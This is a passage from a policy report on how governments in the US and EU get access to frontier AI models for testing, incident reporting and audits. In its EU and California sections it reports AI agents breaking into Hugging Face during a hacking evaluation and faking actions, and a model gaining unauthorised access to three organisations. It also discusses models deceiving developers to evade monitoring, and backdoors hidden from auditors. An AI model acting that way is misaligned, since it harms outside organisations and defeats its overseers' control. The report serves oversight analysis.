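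The announcement also leaves much to the developer's discretion. Its use of "frequently" implies that some models arrived with their safeguards on. It sets no minimum time for a test and does not mention weights, training data or the developer's own test results. If the centre finds a fault, the developer decides whether to fix it, because the agreements support only "voluntary product improvements".

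The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that had not been released. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The announcement does not list the evaluations, and each one could be anything from a quick automated test to weeks of work by specialists. Some may not have needed an agreement. The centre published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and anyone can download DeepSeek's open models.

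Later in May the announcement disappeared from the government's website. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the address first showed an error message and later redirected to the centre's home page. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why. The deletion removed the government's main public account of the agreements, but it does not show that they lapsed.

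### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A month earlier, the press had reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models, but the signed order is voluntary.

It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

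The same bodies had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order requires the three bodies to consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director, but it doesn't mention the testing centre.

| | The centre's agreements | The framework under the order |
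|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The centre, with help from other agencies | National security and cybersecurity agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models are covered |
| Which models | New models from five companies | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Which risks | Hacking, biology and chemical weapons | Hacking |
| How long | No period in the May 2026 announcement | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
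| Power to block a release | None | None |

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered the model for two days would still comply with the order's wording. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, which is close to the minimum that the European code describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

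The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. If the NSA found a model dangerous, it could warn the developer but could not use this order to stop the release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The scheme's focus on hacking already excludes a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The centre's own agreements could still cover such a model, which is a reason to keep both schemes.

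The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as cybersecurity assessments that were voluntary for developers. The standards behind them are classified, according to *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026), which also reported that the White House had briefed companies but had announced no agreements with them.

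### How voluntary the arrangement is

In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much machinery it creates, including classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period. Developers soon had another reason to cooperate.

The ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models came ten days after Trump signed the order. In a letter of 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the company disabled access to them. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could obtain the models and that attackers could use them. Anthropic called the government's concerns unspecified, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House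 security directive*.

That summer, while the administration was deciding who could use new models, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman spoke with Lutnick about one release. The conversation was part of weeks of negotiations between the industry and the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

A developer that has watched the government shut off a rival's model has a strong reason to join a voluntary review. The government's testers may therefore have more dependable access than the order's text suggests. But that access depends on what particular officials want at the time, and a developer cannot look up in advance what will satisfy them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework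 close hold fuels industry concerns*.

### Who has read the framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went over it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said that the White House did not plan to publish it and would give details only to companies that took part. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same plan.

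AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. The companies under review had therefore read rules that most people who might want to check the review had not read.

More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories, because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

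A lawsuit has not made the framework public either. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the government then declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked companies to withhold models from Britain.

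The government's testers thus have access to information that secrecy keeps from everyone else. Secrecy may also limit the testers' own access. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. This matters most for developers that publish their models' weights, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. A review before release is the government's only chance to act on such a model, and some of these developers may not know how to ask for one.

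### The national security case for secrecy

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The case for secrecy is strong, but it has to be inferred from the order, statements by its supporters and the nature of the tests.

A good test of hacking ability contains sensitive material. If the NSA builds tasks from software flaws and attack methods it knows about, publishing them would reveal to hostile governments what the agency knows and which American systems are weak. Published tasks would also soon stop working as a test, because developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident. A published threshold would let a company adjust a model to score just below it.

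Results can be as sensitive as the tasks. A report that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks lets thieves know which model to steal and attackers know how little time they have before defenders repair their systems. UK AISI's Zero Energy results show that such a report could be true. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wants the centre to publish more, accepted in a letter to the White House that adversaries might steal American technology and that the NSA's expertise was critical (Budd (2026)).

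Confidentiality may also improve access. Developers have more reason to share a model's weaknesses with people who will keep them secret, and the order promises to protect confidential information and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers, which is another reason to limit who sees those details. The administration says its purpose is to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), and it could reasonably put that ahead of informing the public.

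These arguments justify secrecy about test questions, thresholds and fresh results. They are much weaker for keeping the framework's procedures secret, because an attacker would gain little from learning how long a review lasts, what kind of access a developer must give or how the developer can dispute a finding. UK AISI published its main Zero Energy results, so a government can report a worrying result about hacking without publishing the method.

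Secret tests can also be checked without being made public. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, with government agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since the order contains none.

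The proposal would take time and money, which its author considers manageable. Independence is a harder problem, because these research centres already work for the agencies whose judgments they would be checking. They would therefore probably be better at finding technical errors than at challenging a decision those agencies had strong reasons to defend.

### Reports stopped and supervisors changed

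On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the June order into effect. The article was Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", and this account of it relies on the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

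Members of both parties objected. Budd cited the article in his letter of 26 June and asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its findings helped other researchers and that its reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports and removing documents about the testing agreements. He argued that the centre's failure to publish findings on Chinese models and its lack of a permanent director made the situation riskier (Khanna (2026)).

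The original story relied on anonymous sources, but later events support it. In November, three months after the framework was complete, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The pause has therefore lasted well beyond the order's 60-day deadline, although officials could argue that they are still carrying out the order.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job in April 2026 after four days. He had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job, but White House officials were worried about his ties to the company, according to press reports summarised by Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) described his departure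 as a resignation, while Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced both men out.

Around the time Burns left, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce official quoted by the news site The Information. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story on 12 October. The story also said that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. Budd had addressed his June letter to Kratsios and Cairncross, which suggests he already thought they decided what the centre could publish.

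On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The centre formally remains in the Commerce Department, and the head of NIST is its acting director. By October reporters were calling it by its third name, CAISSI, which includes "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

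Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Both views could be right, since a better-funded centre could test more models but have less freedom to report what it found. The published accounts give no example of the White House changing a finding.

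### What outsiders can still establish

Outsiders know the agreements exist because the government announced them. They can also see when the centre stops publishing reports and when its directors leave. Developers may disclose individual tests, as OpenAI did when it mentioned government testing in its safety report on o1, but a company can choose which tests to mention and how to describe them.

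Outsiders cannot tell whether a particular model passed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a serious hidden danger. If the centre publishes nothing whether or not it finds the danger, its silence is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10 percent. The model's release would be reassuring only if the government reliably delayed models that failed. The June order gives it no power to do so, and the action against Anthropic shows only that officials will sometimes intervene by other means.

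The Associated Press contrasted AI oversight with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and shares them with the public. Buyers can therefore compare two cars without trusting either manufacturer. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but as of November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

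Outsiders also cannot tell whether access limits the centre. By May 2026 it was receiving unreleased models, often without safeguards, from five of the most capable developers. Its budget was small and it was on its second director in a month, so money and stable leadership look more urgent than a sixth agreement. This is a guess, because a developer may have refused requests for weights or internal test results, and neither side would have had to disclose the refusal. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that cuts to agencies and outside influence undermine trust in the government's ability to oversee AI risks.

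Congress could get better answers without publishing secrets. Its members can question officials in closed sessions, and the Commerce Department's inspector general has a statutory right to the department's records, including the centre's. The inspector general could report how often developers refused a request, how long the centre had access to each model and how many of the faults it found were fixed before release, without revealing any test questions.

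## Laws that compel disclosure, and their first uses on AI developers

The British and American testing bodies see what developers agree to show them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents and model access from developers, and to fine those that refuse. As of early December, it had used only its power to request information, according to published accounts. American state laws do less, mostly requiring developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents without giving officials access to the models.

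### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules.

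The process usually starts with a request for information. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask developers for the documentation the Act requires them to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess whether they comply (European Commission, *Article 91*). Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

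The next power is to test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

- the information it has gathered is not enough to tell whether the developer complies;
- it wants to investigate the systemic risks of one of the most advanced models, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

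The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

The Act does not spell out how deep this access goes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules, says that it may include:

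- sending inputs to the model through an API, the connection that other software uses;
- the model's weights and source code;
- the computers that host the model;
- inspecting and changing the state of the system while using it;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The access ranges from black-box to white-box and includes some outside-the-box access. No published agreement with the British or American testers promises as much access. The developer also must not impose technical limits that seriously impede an appropriate evaluation.

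The Commission can require a developer to turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the test, because a developer that could read the evaluators' questions could train its next model to answer them well. Turning off the logging also leaves the developer with less evidence if it later wants to dispute the result.

The rules on outside experts may be harder to satisfy. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. But the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked with the companies that build them, so a strict reading would shrink an already small pool.

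The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the penalties. If T is a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, then

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

For a developer with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine under the EU AI Act is 3% of turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, giving a misleading answer and refusing access to a model, so a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence. The actual fine might be lower for a late document than for a dangerous model, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

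The procedure also protects developers. They get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings in writing, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, and the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct.

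In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, it can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The American order of June 2026 contains no comparable power.

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions questioning employees under oath or searching a company's offices. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt could compel testimony, which helped it show that a department's written explanation was false. Without these powers, the AI Office would have to catch a false explanation mainly by comparing it with other documents or with the model's behaviour.

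### From goodwill to formal requests

These powers came too late for the first models that developers released only to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA also supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit.

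This offer does not show that ENISA tested the model or that the AI Office received any results. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that complying with information requests and, where necessary, providing access to models would become mandatory in August. Until then, the Commission could not fine a company for refusing its requests. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety at the time, so it had at least some people who could have made use of better access.

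The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Virkkunen would not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked these companies about:

- their digital and physical security, including how they would stop people or an AI from stealing a model;
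- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Many developers had published only brief summaries, or none. The informal approach had thus already failed with some companies, even on a fairly undemanding request.

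According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

The request's title may matter legally. Euractiv reported that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for not responding. Article 91 describes only one kind of request. If the Commission always works in two stages, a company can gain time by ignoring the first request without risking a fine.

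In October the requests became linked to particular incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI because its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

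This is the best evidence so far that the power to compel disclosure adds something to voluntary cooperation, because the regulator still lacked what it wanted after the companies had cooperated. However, the account comes from one news organisation, and nobody has published either the voluntary documents or the later replies. It is also unclear whether the reported requests were the August ones or a second set.

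Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

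Opening formal proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine. It would not give the Commission deeper access, because the detailed rules let it use its information and testing powers before then.

The Commission may therefore legally ask for a model's weights. Only using that power can show whether a developer hands them over, how long it takes, and whether the AI Office's staff can do anything with them. As of early December, the Commission had not announced that it had used Article 92 on any model. OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to its requests, but outsiders could not tell whether the replies were complete.

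The Act also requires developers to tell the AI Office about "serious incidents" without being asked and without undue delay, though it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack on Hugging Face. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident anyway and was in contact with the company, but it might have had no reason to ask if the incident had received less publicity.

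### Whether the Act covers internal tests

Both sets of hacks happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to a developer's internal tests. If they are right, the exemption could limit the Commission's access to information as well as its power to fine. It can request only the information it needs to assess compliance, and a company could argue that the Commission does not need records of an exempt test.

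The argument combines three parts of the Act:

1. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.
2. Article 2(8), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service.
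3. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

On a literal reading, the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI calls a research prototype, falls outside the definition, however dangerous it was. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, attributes the problem to the Act's drafters, who had in mind a finished model on sale, whereas these incidents involved models still in development.

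There are good arguments that the Article 2(8) exemption does not apply. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents damaged real organisations. But the companies had not planned to test their models on those organisations, so a court would have to decide whether a closed test becomes a real-world test when an agent escapes from it.

A stronger argument is that parts of the Act already apply during development. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that a company must tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is developing will be among the most advanced. Article 55 also requires developers of such models to assess and reduce risks from development, as well as from sale and use. These duties would mean little if the Act did not apply before release. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents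 could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Whether a model is exempt also depends on how the company was using it. If employees rely on an unreleased model for everyday work, the company has arguably put it into service, and research is no longer its sole purpose. A prototype that runs only in experiments is easier to defend as exempt.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The exemption has not yet stopped the Commission from getting answers, since both companies replied. It will matter more if the Commission asks for something they badly want to withhold, such as the weights of an unreleased model.

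Some critics think that even full access would leave a gap in oversight. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. The Act does not require them to disclose these decisions as choices. The paper proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Hungary has proposed a more direct remedy: placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

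### How long it took with X

The Commission has had similar powers over large online platforms for longer, under the Digital Services Act. Its case against the social network X gives some idea of the pace to expect. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023, partly over how X handled the risks of illegal content and disinformation.

In January 2025 it turned to the recommender system, the software that decides which posts people see. According to the Commission's announcement of 17 January 2025, it made three demands:

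- internal documents on the recommender system and recent changes to it, by 15 February 2025;
- preservation of internal documents about future changes, until the end of 2025 unless the investigation finished sooner;
- access to some of X's commercial APIs, so that officials could examine for themselves how X moderated content and how accounts went viral.

The Commission's announcements do not show how much X handed over or how useful it was, but the evidence led to no quick decision. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for other breaches: misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for outside researchers. In January 2026 it extended the investigation of the recommender system to cover X's planned switch to one based on Grok, an AI model.

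The demand for documents came 13 months after the case opened, and the question it concerned was still unresolved a year later. By then X was already replacing the system. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so an investigation at this pace would often reach a decision about a model no longer in use.

This is only one case, and a contentious one. A company that wants to keep selling its models to European businesses may cooperate faster than X did. The order to preserve documents is also worth copying, though Article 91 does not mention such orders. The Los Angeles auditors could not recover records that the police had never kept, and a developer may not keep its records of an experiment for long either.

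### What American laws let government see

The US federal government also briefly required AI developers to report to it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order required companies to report when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests.

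The reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI began during training, so it would have covered an unreleased prototype that was large enough. In January 2024 the White House announced that the government had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department. The department proposed a rule for regular reports that September but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The information companies sent in that time is not public, so it is hard to judge whether officials learned anything they could not have got by asking.

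California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) outlines the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main trigger | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Training or planning a model above 10²⁶ operations | Reports on training plans, security and safety tests |
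| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A model above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Registration; published safety frameworks; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
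| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to the other two states', plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

Under these laws, the developer still chooses most of what the government reads. A company writes its own safety framework and initially decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. California adds some safeguards by banning false or misleading statements about serious risks and protecting employees who report those risks. Officials there may therefore learn from a whistleblower what a company left out.

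The Illinois audits could change this, because an independent auditor, not a state official, will check the company's claims every year. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and who pays them. The first audits are not due until 2028.

According to Huxiu's commentary, the main disclosure duties in the American laws arise when a company deploys a model, although Illinois's law also covers companies that develop models. The laws address internal use less directly, through risk assessments and audits. California, for example, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

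Congress has not restored the federal duty. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a proposal, so it gives the government no access yet. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would require audits of frontier companies.

### Why California did not have to hear about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face was among the most serious AI incidents of 2026, yet it reportedly fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the law's narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

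1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury. Nobody died or was hurt in the July attack.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack did not come close to this.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
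4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

The fourth kind comes closest, because the agents' faked actions might count as deception. The agents were in an evaluation, but it was designed to measure hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI, so a regulator could argue that the exception for evaluations did not apply. The regulator would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would make the first judgment on that.

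A definition based on injuries and very large losses spares a small state office trivial reports, but it also excludes many near misses, which are often the most useful warnings. The same event could therefore be reportable under EU law but not under California's. A shorter deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, would not help with incidents outside the definition.

### What a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses

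Lawmakers chose computing power as a trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because the size of a training run used to be a fair guide to a model's ability. It is becoming a less reliable one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

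A developer that has trained one model using more than 10²⁶ operations must meet SB 53's general duties, so Anthropic could still be covered as a company even if its most capable model is below that threshold. But the duties to publish a report on a new model and to report critical incidents apply only to models above the threshold. California may therefore learn less about Anthropic's most capable model than about an older, weaker one.

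A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that training becomes six times more efficient each year, which is roughly the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). If a given level of ability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

C ÷ 6ᵗ

A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today is at three times California's threshold. A year later, a developer can match it with 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. The second model can do the same harm as the first, but it isn't subject to the same duties.

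The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, so it would still cover the second model. But after another year, a model with the same ability would take about 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and fall below both thresholds.

California's count of operations includes those used in later fine-tuning and other major changes, as well as in the original training run. Anthropic may have counted differently, so its statement does not prove that each of those models is outside SB 53. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, so regulators who relied on outside estimates would have thought the law covered more models than it did. To check the real figure, they would need the developer's training records.

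A revenue threshold is easy to check and does not become outdated when training gets cheaper, but it misses a small company with a dangerous model. The EU allows for more judgment by letting the European Commission change the computing threshold or designate further models as posing systemic risk, based on their tested abilities, number of users or access to tools.

Designating a model for its abilities is the most flexible of these triggers, but officials can hardly do so unless someone has tested the model, and developers run the earliest tests. The duty to notify the Commission of advanced models in development helps, as does the scientific panel, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Even so, officials may not learn that a small model from an unfamiliar company is dangerous until it causes an accident.

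### Subpoenas, a lawsuit and a federal "must"

American authorities also have general powers that predate AI and do not depend on a computing threshold. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

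Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Axios also reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. An executive who has to answer follow-up questions finds it harder to rely on a carefully drafted reply. The EU's powers over AI models include no obvious equivalent to compelled testimony.

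The FTC has broad powers to investigate whether a company treated consumers unfairly or misled them, for instance by overstating its safeguards. Those powers apply less naturally to a dangerous prototype that no customer has used and about which the company has made no claims. The agency also has to understand the material it receives, and expertise in advertising claims does not necessarily help with millions of words of agent transcripts. It has not published what the companies handed over.

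On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the case goes ahead, the state can seek internal documents and sworn testimony through discovery, in which each side must give relevant evidence to the other. California could then obtain far more information about the attack than an incident report under SB 53 would have contained.

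A lawsuit has other weaknesses as a substitute for a reporting duty. It begins after the harm, OpenAI can contest each demand in court, and the judge may keep commercially sensitive evidence secret. If the parties settle early, the state may never see most of the documents.

The newest federal demand has the least clear legal force. President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, so the statement suggests a change of position. But the order he signed in June set up only a voluntary scheme, and a developer that failed to report an incident would not breach it. Unless the task force can point to another law that penalizes failure to report, its demand is only a strongly worded request. Developers may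 well comply anyway, given the action against Anthropic that summer.

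## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

The European Commission can legally demand a model's weights. Researchers have begun to test whether its staff would find more with the weights than with ordinary queries. They typically build models with known faults, give auditors different levels of access and compare how often the auditors find the faults. The value of access has varied greatly between tasks. In several experiments extra access added little, and in some it made the auditor's answers worse.

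### Two positions from 2024

Casper and colleagues argued in detail against relying on black-box access. Industry had lobbied for the opposite view. In 2021, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google argued there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

Casper and colleagues objected that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Queries also cannot show whether a response comes from the model itself or from the filters around it. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

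One study compared 14 auditing techniques by the access each one needs. An auditor who can only send queries can use four of them, and seeing the model's word probabilities adds one. Five more, including fine-tuning and most ways of studying the model's internal activity, need white-box access or an arrangement that lets the auditor run any process on the model without copying it. The last four need outside-the-box access. The comparison shows what an auditor could try at each level, but not how many more faults each technique would find.

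By contrast, Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum. The same training data can produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor cannot tell from the data alone how the finished model behaves. Queries test the finished model, including in situations that have not yet arisen. They also reveal few trade secrets and need no redesign when the developer changes the model's internal structure, so an oversight body could apply one standard test to many companies.

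The two positions differ mainly on the starting point. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more than queries. Casper and colleagues want deeper access for audits that call for more scrutiny.

Cen and Alur also showed how the burden of proof affects access. Suppose a law lets a hiring program's selection rates for two groups differ by at most 5 percentage points. If f is the program, define

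g(f) = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − 0.05

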